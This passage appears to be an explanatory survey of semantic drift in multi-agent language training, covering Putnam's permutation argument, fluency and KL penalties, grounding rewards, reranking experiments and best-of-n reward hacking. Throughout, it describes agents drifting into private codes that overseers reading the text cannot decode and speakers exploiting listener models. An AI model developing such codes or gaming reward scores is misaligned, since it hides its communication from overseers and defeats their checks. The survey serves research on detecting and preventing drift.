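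How much this helps depends on how common different scenes are. Each scene has a counterpart in which red things are green and green things are red. A speaker that has swapped the two words describes each scene as an English speaker would describe its counterpart. If each scene is as common as its counterpart, the swap therefore doesn't change the overall frequencies of the speaker's sentences. Scenes and their counterparts are exactly equally common in the button game with equally common shapes, but not in the world at large, where scenes with red blood are much more common than scenes with green blood. The third premise is therefore false for a swap of "red" and "green" across everything people talk about.

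Agents usually talk about much less than that. If their task never brings up blood, the sentence "blood is green" never appears. They can also swap "red" and "green" only when talking about buttons and still call blood red, since the training rewards nothing outside the task. Some pairs of words are used almost symmetrically even in general text. Most sentences containing "left" would be about as likely with "right", except those about subjects like handedness and the position of the heart.

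Even when revealing sentences come up, the penalty is an average over all messages. Suppose one message in 50 mentions something with a well-known colour, and the wrong colour word makes the sentence e⁴, or about 55, times less likely. The average fluency score then falls by 4/50, or 0.08. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty is 0.008, as small as for the swap in the button game. If one message in two mentioned such a thing, the penalty would be 0.2 and the objection would be strong. A fluency score can therefore protect a word's meaning only to the extent that the task calls for sentences that would look strange if the word had another meaning.

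### Reassigning every word at once

The agents could avoid writing "blood is green" too by reassigning more words. If they also used "blood" for plant sap and "sap" for blood, they could keep writing "blood is red" and mean that sap is green. Their sentences about blood in veins or on bandages would then sound odd, because they would say "sap", but the agents could reassign "vein" and "bandage" as well.

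The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed how far this can go. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) uses three sprinters. Usain Bolt and Asafa Powell are Jamaican, and Justin Gatlin is not.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Bolt" | Bolt | Gatlin |
| "Powell" | Powell | Bolt |
| "Gatlin" | Gatlin | Powell |
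| "is Jamaican" | applies to Bolt and Powell | applies to Gatlin and Bolt |

Under the shuffled interpretation, "Bolt is Jamaican" is about Gatlin, and it is true because "is Jamaican" now applies to him. "Powell is Jamaican" is still true, and "Gatlin is Jamaican" is still false. Someone who could check only which sentences were true would find no difference between the two interpretations.

The same trick works for any body of sentences, however large. A model of a theory is an assignment of things to words that makes the theory's sentences true. In *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments*, Button gives the general result as the Permutation Theorem, by which any theory with a non-trivial model has several distinct models with the same structure. Because the structures match, no further sentence in the same language can be true in one of these models and false in another.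 Putnam also extended the idea to merely possible situations, by defining an interpretation on which "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees in the actual world, but "A cat is on a mat" is true in exactly the same possible situations as under the usual interpretation.

Putnam aimed the argument at metaphysical realism, the view that the world is as it is regardless of what anyone thinks about it. He eventually rejected it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*. The mathematics does not depend on that dispute. Button, who defends the theorem against technical objections, notes that it needs only very weak assumptions about sets.

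Putnam's example of cats and cherries differs from the reversed buttons, so it does not prove that fluency scores miss meaning swaps. A speaker with Putnam's strange interpretation would write "A cat is on a mat" in exactly the situations where people do. A score conditioned on the scene would therefore be the same as for an ordinary speaker, and a human reader who took the sentence at face value would be right about the cat. A reversed speaker writes "push blue" where people would write "push red", which preserves how often each sentence appears overall but changes the situations it appears in. A model given the scene can therefore detect the reversed speaker, although it could not determine what "cat" really refers to in Putnam's example.

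For semantic drift, the theorem shows only that no amount of text is guaranteed to pin every word to its usual referent, because some reassignments leave every true sentence true. It doesn't show that training would ever find such a reassignment. In Putnam's example, what "cat" refers to depends on whether some cat is on some mat and some cherry is on some tree. Agents have no evident reason to learn such a contrived definition when simply swapping two words earns the same reward.

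### What an eavesdropper can learn

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey. The training text contains the expressions but not the intents. They illustrate this with two English speakers who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting one speaker's replies, but it could not pick out a coconut from a set of objects because it has never seen the islands.

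The octopus then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. When A describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus passes as B by replying "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said about similar messages. But when A is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail.

Critics doubt that the octopus has to fail. Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, point out that people might fail this test too, and that text from the web could well contain usable advice about bears. Michael reports that the language model GPT-3 produced reasonable-sounding advice when a blogger coaxed it. He thinks such results miss the story's point, which is to draw attention to what B knows and the octopus does not.

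The argument about fluency scores holds even if the critics are right that language models can learn what words mean. The octopus could know English perfectly and still not see what was happening on A's island when A wrote a message. A fluency score is also computed without that information, so it cannot show whether the message is right.

The octopus story also leaves out the feature that matters most for drift, which is that a fluency model learns from one community's text and then scores another's messages. The octopus learned from A and B, so if they had always said "coconut" for mangoes, it would have learned that pattern and predicted their messages just as well. A fluency model is like an octopus that has moved to a different cable. The octopus may notice that some sentences are more common there, but it cannot tell whether the new islanders use words differently or have different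 things to talk about on their island.

The button game has the same ambiguity. Suppose a log contains "push blue" 70% of the time, when English speakers used to send "push red" that often. The pair may have reversed its code, or squares may have become the more common shape. Both explanations fit the log equally well. If an overseer knew independently that 70% of the shapes were still triangles, about 14 messages would on average give odds of over 100 to 1 in favour of the reversed code. But the text doesn't supply that knowledge of the scenes.

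### Formal limits on recovering meaning from text

Two mathematical results make parts of the octopus argument precise. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) study a learner that can ask an oracle whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, which is more help than the octopus had. The idea comes from computer code. Programmers write assertions such as `x == 3` that they expect to be true, so the text of a program carries some information about what the program does.

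Their first theorem shows that a learner can work out which expressions are equivalent if every expression has the same value wherever it is valid. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and labels each expression with the first string that the oracle declares equal to it, so "2+2" and "4" get the same label. But the labels do not identify the values, so even in this favourable case the learner could not detect a consistent swap. If two values changed places throughout the language, the oracle would give the same answers, just as it would answer that "red" and "blue" differ under either code in the button game.

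Merrill and colleagues' second theorem is a negative result about expressions whose values depend on context. They construct a family of small programming languages that differ only in a hidden number *m*, which may be infinite. Programs in these languages check whether some number *n* is less than *m*. After any finite number of questions, the learner has tested values of *n* only up to some maximum, so it cannot tell an infinite *m* from a finite one just above that maximum. It will therefore get some expressions wrong. They compare *m* to a cryptographic key, without which outsiders cannot understand the language.

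The theorem does not establish that two agents with a private code have such a key. The proof relies on *n* having no limit. If the limit is known, a learner can find *m* in a few questions by repeatedly halving the range. The button game has only two successful codes, so the theorem does not apply to it. Merrill and colleagues also say they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect a similar result to hold there.

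Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, put a numerical limit on how well anything can recover a speaker's intended meaning from an utterance alone. They write *M* for the meaning, *U* for the utterance and *C* for the context, which covers everything else the speaker and listener share. Entropy, written *H*, measures uncertainty. What remains uncertain about the meaning once the utterance is known splits into two parts:

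$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

Some of an utterance's ambiguity remains even in context, but this part is small when people understand each other. The rest is uncertainty that context resolves and the utterance alone cannot. In Mandarin, for example, a speaker can leave out the pronoun in "Do you have chewing gum?" A listener who has just had dinner with the speaker knows who is meant, but someone who reads only the words has to guess.

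Their first theorem turns this uncertainty into a ceiling on accuracy. If there are |*M*| possible meanings, the probability *p* of choosing the right one satisfies

$$p \le 1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - H_2(p)}{\log(|M|-1)}$$

where *H*₂*(p)* is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*. The ceiling applies to anything computed from the utterance, including the internal states of a perfect language model trained on unlimited text. (With only two meanings the fraction is undefined, and the inequality behind the theorem reduces to *H*₂*(p)* ≥ *H(M | U)*.)

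Cheng and Cotterell checked the ceiling on 904,996 short utterances from Chinese television subtitles, 20.3% of which left out the pronoun. The ceiling for identifying the intended pronoun was about 93%. A simple rule that copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I" got 85%, and decoders trained on the internal states of six models did little better. In a second test, on 38,975 rounds of a colour-naming game, the ceiling for recovering the intended colour to within a set distance was 70%, and all six models stayed below it. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. Cheng and Cotterell think that state-of-the-art models might come closer to the ceiling, but they could not exceed it because it comes from the language, not the model.

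A reader who sees only the text therefore lacks information even when no words have drifted. The result also applies to drift if we treat the pair's code as part of the context that the agents share and the overseer lacks. Suppose the shapes are equally common and the overseer thinks each code equally likely. Then *H(M | U, C)* is zero, the second term is one bit, and the overseer cannot identify the shape from a single message more than half the time. If the overseer is right to put the chance of a reversed code at 1%, the uncertainty falls to about 0.08 bits and the overseer can identify the shape up to 99% of the time. The theorem is therefore compatible with reading agents' messages quite successfully if drift is rare, but it gives no information about how rare drift is.

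The ceiling also does not cover the error an English reader makes with a reversed pair, because it describes the best possible decoder for a given community of speakers. Within the reversed pair, "push blue" always means a triangle, so the message leaves no uncertainty and the ceiling is 100%. An overseer who reads the message as English still misunderstands it, because that decoder fits a different community. If the pair uses its code consistently, seeing one message together with its shape is enough to correct the mistake. Without the shapes, even a million more messages would not correct it if the shapes are equally common.

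## What happened when fluency was added to the reward

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test of a fluency reward, using a translation game in which every French sentence comes with a human English translation. The agents don't use these translations during joint training, so the researchers could use them afterwards to measure how far the speaker's English had drifted.

The speaker and listener were small recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time. They first learned to translate from transcripts of TED talks. Joint training then used 30,000 photographs, each with a caption in French, English and German. For a French caption, let *e* be the speaker's English message, *g* the correct German caption and *i* the photograph. The three rewards were:

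$$R_{\text{task}} = \log p_B(g \mid e)$$

$$R_{\text{fluency}} = \log p_B(g \mid e) + \beta_{LM}\,\log p_{LM}(e)$$

$$R_{\text{image}} = \log p_B(g \mid e) + \beta_{G}\,\log p_G(i \mid e)$$

The first term in all three rewards is the log-probability that the listener gives to the correct German. The fluency reward adds the message's fluency score, which depends only on the English. The image reward adds a score for grounding, which ties words to things outside the text. This score comes from a separate model, trained on captioned photographs, that rates how well the photograph fits the message. The speaker never sees the photograph. Some agents trained with both extra terms, and the weights β set how much each term counts.

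### How much of the English came back

The main metric was BLEU, which measures how many of a translation's words and short word sequences also occur in a human translation. It runs from 0 to 100 and penalises translations that are too short. English BLEU measures how close the speaker's messages stayed to human English, and German BLEU measures how well the pair did its task.

| Reward | Text used to train the fluency model | English BLEU | German BLEU |
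|---|---|---|---|
| None (before joint training) | – | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Task only | – | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Task and images | – | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Task and fluency | General text | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Task and fluency | Image captions | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Task, fluency and images | General text | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Task, fluency and images | Image captions | 26.24 | 27.86 |

With the task reward alone, the German score rose by about 8 points and the English score fell by more than half. Adding a fluency reward based on general text recovered 62% of the English loss, and one based on image captions recovered 86%. The fluency reward takes no account of the French, but it could recover this much because the speaker began with mostly correct English and much of what it lost was grammar. A reward that discourages output like "table table table" pushes the speaker back towards whole sentences, and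 the sentences it had already learned to produce for a French caption were mostly correct translations.

The agents also did not need a private code to do well. When Lee and colleagues froze the speaker and trained only the listener, German BLEU reached 22.37. Letting the English collapse added about two points, and a fluency reward added another two to three.

Captions may have worked better than general text for two reasons. A fluency model trained on many captions has learned which words people usually use to describe photographs, so it can penalise an odd choice of word more reliably. The speaker, which had learned its English from talks, also learns to write in the style of a caption, and this alone would raise BLEU because the human translations are captions. More text did not help by itself, since a fluency model trained on the general text and two sets of captions together gave an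 English BLEU of 23.60, lower than the score with either set of captions alone.

Agents given the fluency reward but not the image reward wrote slightly more fluent English than agents given both, as measured by a language model trained on general text. But their messages were further from the human translations, so choosing between the two groups by fluency would have meant picking the one that had drifted more.

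### Which words came back

BLEU gives no extra weight to the words that carry most of the meaning. One of the human captions is "a child sitting on a rock formation". Scored on its own, an exact copy gets 100. Replacing "child" with "punk" lowers the score to 64, and so does replacing it with "kid". Leaving out only the second "a" lowers it to 51, because the missing article breaks up more of the matching word sequences and makes the sentence too short. A speaker could therefore gain many points by putting its articles back while still using the wrong nouns.

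Lee and colleagues also counted words by class, which is more informative here. They checked how often the speaker produced a word that appeared in the human translation:

| Word class | Task only | Task and fluency | Task, fluency and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to" | .22 | .55 | .62 |
| Full stops | .36 | .84 | .88 |
| Determiners ("a", "the") | .57 | .72 | .74 |
| Nouns | .38 | .39 | .43 |
| Verbs | .17 | .18 | .26 |
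| Adjectives | .32 | .21 | .33 |
| Adverbs | .26 | .25 | .29 |

The fluency reward restored the parts of a sentence that are easiest to predict from the surrounding text. Full stops rose from 36% to 84%, and "to" from 22% to 55%. Nouns and verbs each changed by only one percentage point, and adjectives fell by 11 points, which suggests that the reward did not bring the speaker back to ordinary English in general.

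The fluency score plausibly explains the fall in adjectives. Each extra word usually lowers the score, so the speaker gains by writing shorter sentences. Adjectives are among the easiest words to leave out because a sentence normally stays grammatical without them.

The sentence about the old man in a black jacket fits this explanation. The task-only speaker wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table", then repeated "table" several times. The message is barely English, but it contains "black", and the listener's German mentions a black shirt. When the fluency-trained speaker left out "black", the German had no colour either, so the speaker had not conveyed the colour through another word. With the image reward added, the speaker wrote "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table".

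The fluency reward also narrowed the speaker's vocabulary. On one set of test sentences, the human translations contained 5,303 different tokens, the task-only messages 4,933 and the fluency-trained messages 3,819. The speaker copied patterns from the text the fluency score was based on. Quotation marks are rare in captions, but they became its second most common token, and it sometimes ended a message with a pair of them.

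The image reward brought the largest gains in the word classes that had lagged under the fluency reward. Adjectives rose from 21% to 33% and verbs from 18% to 26%, as one would expect from a score that depends on what is in the photograph. The recovery was modest, though. The grounded speaker still produced fewer than half of the nouns in the human translations, and adjectives only returned to their level under the task reward alone.

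These percentages have several weaknesses as evidence of semantic drift. A noun counts as missing whether the speaker left it out, used a synonym or used a word with a different meaning. The table also has no row for the speaker before joint training, so it compares the rewards with each other but does not show how many more nouns were missing after joint training than before. The test sentences came from the TED talks, whereas joint training used only captions, so the speaker may have forgotten some of the missing words because captions rarely need them.

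### Which agents changed the meaning of a word

The clearest change of meaning is still "punk" for "child", which one speaker wrote in 15 of 35 sentences. Lee and colleagues saw such changes in agents trained on the task reward alone and, to a lesser extent, in agents that also had the fluency reward. They saw none in agents with both the fluency and image rewards.

"Punk" is the only case with a count. The paper does not say whether the speaker that used it had the fluency reward, but its doubled words make it look like a task-only agent. It wrote, for example, "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", which the listener turned into flawless German for "a child sits on a rock". So the listener had learned the new use of "punk", or at least to write "child" in such sentences.

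One correct German word is weak evidence that "broken" now meant "rock", because the listener had seen thousands of captions and could often guess how a sentence was likely to go on. For another message, "a punk sits sitting sitting next next a airline", it correctly wrote that a child was sitting at a table, but then had the child reading a book instead of eating a snack. It may have got the table from "airline", or it may have guessed. The 15 repetitions matter because a single correct word could be a guess.

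The "punk" case is also not known to be a meaning swap. In a swap, "child" would also have taken on the meaning of "punk", and captions probably offered few occasions for that. Because "child" is much more common in captions, a fluency reward slightly penalizes a speaker each time it uses "punk" instead. A speaker that swaps two equally common words mostly avoids this penalty. The reward may therefore have discouraged changes like "punk" more than it discouraged swaps, but Lee and colleagues did not count swaps, so their results cannot show whether it did.

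Some speakers gave words new meanings while a fluency score was part of their reward, and the score left most content words no closer to the human translation. The experiment does not support a general claim that agents rename things under a fluency reward, and the number of words that changed meaning is unknown.

### How much depends on the set-up

The gains from the image reward are small compared with the differences between runs. With general text, English BLEU rose by 2.02 points, while the standard deviations over three runs were 1.25 without images and 1.91 with them. Lee and colleagues report a significant difference, but they tested only the sentences from one typical run in each group. The test shows that those two speakers wrote different English, but not whether new runs would differ in the same way. The better evidence is that English BLEU rose in all five comparisons, four with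 different fluency models and one with none.

The size of the original collapse also depends on technical choices. The researchers gave the speaker a bonus for varied output, to make it explore, and they stopped training when the German was best, regardless of the quality of the English. They limited each message to the length of the French sentence because the speaker otherwise kept repeating itself.

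JACKHAHA363 (2019), in *Submission for #97*, rebuilt the task-only experiment from an earlier version of the paper and found the same drift. Tuning the learning rate and exploration bonus raised scores above the original results, but not to the level of the grounded agents. The rebuild did not cover the fluency and image rewards, which matter most here.

In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) repeated the game with networks of about the same size and a different training method, which passes the listener's error back into the speaker's choice of words. They also measured meaning by having a separate model read the English message and try to pick the right photograph out of 20, so guessing would succeed 5% of the time.

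| Speaker | English BLEU | Lack of fluency (lower is better) | Right photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Task only | 14.5 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Task only, with limited length | 23.41 | 5.04 | 18.9% |

Without a limit on message length, every measure got worse. With the limit, fluency was still almost as bad, but the messages identified the photograph nearly as well as before. Much of the damage was to grammar. A fall or recovery in BLEU or fluency is therefore poor evidence, on its own, of whether words have changed their meanings. The photograph test is rough, though, since the model picked correctly only about a fifth of the time even before joint training.

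Lu and colleagues also tried a fluency reward, using a language model trained on captions. As in the original experiment, adding it improved both the English and the German compared with the task reward alone. Drift remained larger than under their own method, in which the speaker periodically imitates a recent copy of itself. They did not break these results down by word class.

Their version of a KL penalty did worse than no penalty at all, on both the English and the German. The reference model saw only text. For such a model π₀ and a speaker π, the penalty splits into two parts:

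$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = -H(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{m\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi_0(m)\big]$$

Reducing the second part makes messages more fluent. Reducing the first part raises the entropy *H*, which makes the speaker's choice of message more random. Lu and colleagues blame the first part for the poor result. A text-only penalty may cause a further problem, because it also grows with the amount of information that messages carry about the scene, and so works against the speaker's task of telling different French sentences apart. Lu and colleagues report results for only one penalty weight but say that others did no better.

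In a simpler game, a single word could be seen losing its meaning. The speaker described objects with five properties, each with five possible values, and each of the 25 values had its own numbered word. After pretraining, the speaker was most likely to use word 22 for value 22, but during joint training on the task reward, word 21 gradually replaced it. By the end, the listener identified more properties correctly than the speaker named correctly, so it must have inferred some of them from wrong words. These agents had pretrained on only ten objects and began with about 65% of the words right, so their vocabulary was easy to change.

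People agreed with the automatic scores about the worst messages. Lu and colleagues had 22 participants choose between pairs of English translations. Participants chose the speaker from before joint training over the task-only speaker in 75% of comparisons when they could see the French, and in 84% when they could not. No one rated messages from agents with a fluency reward, which would have been a more interesting test because readers are likely to trust those messages.

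The same group found the collapse under task-only training again in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), with results averaged over five runs. The paper's measures again included English BLEU and fluency, but not a count of changed words.

Downey, Zhou and colleagues (2022) used a larger model in *Learning to translate by learning to communicate*. They had one part of mBART, a translation model pretrained on 25 languages, describe a photograph so that another part could pick it out. Because they expected drift, they added a KL penalty for diverging from a language model that did not see the photograph. They wanted to improve translation rather than study the messages, and they trained the model further on ordinary text before testing it. One version of the game improved average translation scores in all four language pairs, by 15% for Nepali. Another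 reduced the score for Sinhala from 2.95 to 0.04. Neither result shows whether any word in the messages had changed its meaning.

The evidence for Lee and colleagues' word-class result therefore still comes from small networks from 2019. A modern language model predicts far better which words go together, so its fluency score might penalise "a punk" in a description of a family photograph more heavily, provided the rest of the message made the scene clear. It would also start joint training with much better English. However, *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* describes a Llama model with about a billion parameters whose terms changed in what they referred to as well as in style, under a reward that did not constrain the wording of its reasoning.

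## Why choosing among fluent candidates leaves room for drift

In the experiments with fluency rewards, training changed the network that wrote the sentences, and much of the damage was to grammar. Designers can avoid that damage by freezing the sentence writer and training only the choice of which sentence to send. Lazaridou and colleagues tried this method, reranking, in their picture game, which uses cartoon scenes with about six human captions each. A round of training goes as follows:

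1. A captioning model, which has already learned from human captions, looks at the target picture and produces 20 candidate sentences.
2. A second network scores the candidates, and the speaker sends one of them on the basis of these scores.
3. The listener reads the sentence and picks one of the two pictures.
4. REINFORCE adjusts the scoring network according to whether the pick was right. The captioning model stays as it was.

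The captioning model could therefore have written every message before the game began. But the reward still influences which sentence goes with which pair of pictures, and a jointly trained listener can adapt to those choices.

### Two ways to score a sentence

Lazaridou and colleagues compared two kinds of reranker. For a candidate sentence *m*, a target picture *i*ₜ and a distractor *i*_d, the first, a product of experts, sends the sentence with probability

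$$\pi(m \mid i_t, i_d) \;\propto\; q(m \mid i_t, i_d)\; p(m \mid i_t)^{\lambda}$$

The sign ∝ means that the speaker rescales these products to add up to 1 over the 20 candidates. The trained score *q* merges the two pictures into a single vector and measures how well each sentence matches it. The term *p* is the captioning model's own probability for the sentence, given the target but not the distractor. The exponent λ sets the weight of *p*, which counts fully when λ is 1 and drops out when λ is 0. Without *p*, an improbable sentence that the captioning model happened to produce is at no disadvantage to its most probable one.

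The second kind, the noisy channel, uses

$$\pi(m \mid i_t, i_d) \;\propto\; q(t \mid m, i_t, i_d)\; p(m \mid i_t)$$

Here the trained term estimates the probability that a listener who reads *m* will pick the target *t*. It compares *m* with each picture separately, and the probabilities for the two pictures add up to 1. If "Mike has a hat" scores 0.9 when one picture is the target, it scores 0.1 when the other is. The product of experts has no such constraint and can favour the same sentence in both cases.

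The trained term in both rerankers ignores word order, so it gives "Mike is behind Jenny" and "Jenny is behind Mike" the same score. Only the language term can score them differently.

*Reasoning About Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (Andreas and Klein, 2016) is a predecessor of the noisy channel. Its speaker chose descriptions by reasoning about a model of a listener, which was learned from ordinary captions. *Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener for Contrastive Captioning* (2023) similarly reranks unfinished captions with CLIP, an existing model that measures how well a text matches an image. Neither speaker gets its listener model from playing with a partner. Lazaridou and colleagues' noisy channel learns that model from the game's reward, so the model can adjust if the partner starts to interpret a word differently.

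### How selection can use a captioning error

Captioning models make mistakes. Suppose that 5% of the sentences a captioning model writes about some kind of picture misuse a particular word, and that its 20 attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of them contains the mistake is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

A scoring network that prefers the mistake could therefore send it in 64% of rounds, although the captioning model would still make it only 5% of the time. Rarer mistakes give the scoring network less to work with, unless it chooses from more candidates:

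| How often the captioner makes the mistake | Batches of 20 that contain it | Batches of 100 that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% |

Choosing from 20 candidates can make a sentence at most 20 times as common as it was. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows a related limit: always taking the highest-scoring of *n* candidates changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 2.05 for 20 candidates. Raising the frequency of a mistake from 5% to 64% takes a divergence of only about 1.29. A speaker can therefore stay close to its captioning model by this measure even as an odd use of a word becomes its usual one.

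The speaker also needs an incentive to change what words mean, and a complete swap would lower its reward here. Suppose the captioning model calls dogs "dog" and cats "cat" 95% of the time and mixes them up otherwise. Nearly every batch then contains a correct caption, so a pair that follows English can succeed almost every time. A pair with swapped meanings needs a caption with the wrong noun, which is missing from 36% of batches, so it can succeed only about 64% of the time. The frozen captioner therefore makes the task reward favor English, which it doesn't do in the two-button game.

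This protection exists only because the captioner sees the picture. Lazaridou and colleagues expect reranking to do poorly with general language models, whose samples may not fit the situation at all.

An error is more useful when the correct captions don't separate the pictures. Suppose two scenes both show Mike beside a tent, and the captioner's true sentences fit either picture. A listener who gets only those sentences has to guess and is right half the time. But suppose the captioner also writes "the tent is in the tree" in 5% of its attempts at the first picture and never for the second. If the speaker sends this sentence whenever it is among the candidates, the listener can learn to pick the first picture on reading it and the second picture otherwise. The pair then succeeds in 64% of rounds with the first picture and all rounds with the second, or 82% on average. A person who reads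 the sentence literally still has to guess, because neither picture shows a tent in a tree.

Joint training can easily find such a code. In the two-button game, both agents had to make a mistake in the same round before the reward reinforced a reversed meaning. With Lazaridou and colleagues' listener, one misused word is enough to start the process. The listener finds out which picture was the target after every round, and the update strengthens its association between the sentence it just read and that picture, even if it guessed wrong. Once this new association raises the success rate, REINFORCE raises the scores of sentences with the misused word.

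The actual message "the tent is in the tree", which used "tree" to mean the ground, came from the product of experts with λ at 0. Lazaridou and colleagues report that such shifts in meaning happened occasionally, but give no count. With λ at 1, the product of experts correctly produced "mike and jenny are sitting on the ground" for the same scene.

Larger batches could make the problem worse. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) study language models that draw *n* answers and return the one with the highest score. Because the score is an estimate of quality, the highest-scoring answer tends to be one whose score overstates its quality, much as the winner of an auction tends to have overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under certain conditions, true quality reverses direction at most once as *n* grows, so it may rise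 and then fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows this rise and fall on a set of school mathematics problems.

Sometimes accepting a candidate below the top score helps a little. In one setting with 75 candidates, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) raised the rate of safe task completion from 48.7% to 53.0% this way. In the picture game, the partner's success corresponds to the score, and human understanding corresponds to quality. Lazaridou and colleagues used only batches of 20, so it is unknown how larger batches would change their speakers.

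### What people made of the messages

Lazaridou and colleagues tested their speakers on 1,000 difficult pairs of similar pictures and collected 400 human judgements for each speaker. The table shows how often the jointly trained partner and people picked the right picture, and the average fluency and conditional scores, where values nearer zero are better.

| Speaker | Trained partner | People | Fluency score | Conditional score |
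|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning model alone | 77% | 78% | −8.63 | −7.72 |
| Fine-tuned on the reward, no KL penalty | 82% | 62% | −442.00 | −279.55 |
| Fine-tuned on the reward, with KL penalty | 79% | 69% | −11.75 | −10.78 |
| Product of experts, no language term | 92% | 81% | −10.18 | −8.79 |
| Product of experts, with language term | 91% | 78% | −8.95 | −7.94 |
| Noisy channel | 83% | 86% | −10.02 | −8.59 |

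The rerankers did best with human listeners, who picked the right picture 86% of the time with the noisy channel and 78% with the captioning model. That difference was significant, but neither product of experts was significantly better than the captioning model. The noisy channel came close to the 87% that listeners reached when a simple rule picked the human caption sharing the fewest words with the distractor's captions. In a separate test of 50 rounds, when people could see both pictures and choose a human caption, their listeners picked the right picture 97% of the time.

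However, the comparison with fine-tuning does not isolate the effect of reranking, because the systems differed in two other ways that could each account for some of the gap. The fine-tuned speaker received only the target as input, while the rerankers also received the distractor. Reward training also changed the fine-tuned speaker's image-processing network, which stayed frozen in the rerankers.

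The KL penalty restored fluency much more than understanding. Without it, the fine-tuned speaker described the camping scene as "it is camping camping", with many more repetitions. With a penalty weight of 0.1, it wrote "mike is sitting on the tent", which is normal English, but Mike is not on the tent. Across all the messages, the penalty recovered almost all of the fluency score lost in fine-tuning, but only 7 of the 16 percentage points lost with human listeners.

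The language term in the product of experts produced an even clearer mismatch. Adding it improved both scores and raised the share of the speaker's words that also occurred in human captions from 71% to 78%, but human success fell from 81% to 78%. With 400 judgements each, that fall could easily be chance, but there is no sign of the improvement one would expect from the scores. This is probably because the captioning model doesn't take the distractor into account. "Jenny is wearing a hat" may describe the target very well, but it doesn't help to tell the pictures apart if she wears a hat in both.

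The scores also do not rank the speakers by how well people understood them. The captioning model alone has the best fluency and conditional scores in the table, yet people understood the noisy channel better. Even a conditional score does not measure whether a sentence would help people choose between two pictures. It is also an average over many messages, so a few uses of "tree" for the ground would barely affect it.

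The 11-point gap between partner and people for the product of experts may not be entirely semantic drift. The trained partner may also have learned private implications of true sentences, or how to see past the captioner's ordinary mistakes. When the reranker chose among captions written by people, human listeners did slightly better than the partner, which suggests that false or misworded captions contribute to the gap. But the reranker then had only about five sentences to choose from instead of 20, which weakens the comparison. Joint training also doesn't always give the partner an advantage, since people did slightly better than the partner with the noisy channel.

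### Training against a fixed listener

A listener that never changes cannot learn that "tree" means the ground. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore retrained four of the speakers with their fixed listener. That listener's success with different speakers had been a good predictor of how well people would do. One of the four had kept learning from human captions while it learned the game.

| Speaker | People, after joint training | People, after training with fixed listener | Fixed listener |
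|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with KL penalty | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Captions and game together | 71% | 68% | 80% |
| Product of experts, no language term | 81% | 86% | 93% |
| Noisy channel | 86% | 87% | 88% |

The product of experts scored five points higher with people and nearly matched the noisy channel, which had little room to improve. The speaker that learned from captions and the game together got slightly worse, so a fixed listener does not help every design. With 400 judgements per speaker, changes of five or six points are suggestive but not certain.

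The product of experts also left a gap of seven points between the fixed listener and people. The listener had not adopted any new word meanings, so the gap must have another source. From the start, a neural listener interprets some sentences differently than people do, and a speaker that earns reward from it can learn to prefer those sentences.

*Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) reports an extreme case from a game with three pictures of coloured shapes. The speaker trained with a fixed listener and could send any of about 51,000 tokens. It succeeded 98% of the time with that listener but 37% of the time with new ones, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Only 1% of the tokens it sent normally occur in descriptions of the shapes. The listener gave confident answers even to strings unlike anything in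 its training, so the speaker had learned to send strings that happened to produce the right answer. When the speaker was limited to 15 suitable tokens, it succeeded 80% of the time with new listeners.

Averaging the judgements of 30 separately trained listeners made the reward harder to exploit because the listeners disagreed about strange messages. The share of suitable tokens rose to 48%. Wang, White and colleagues call the original failure semantic drift, but most of it looks more like a collapse into unrelated words than a change in what "red" or "circle" stands for. A frozen captioning model would rarely propose such strings, so reranking would combine well with a fixed listener. Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, likewise note that reranking can be combined with their remedy, which is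 to train agents with a growing population of partners.

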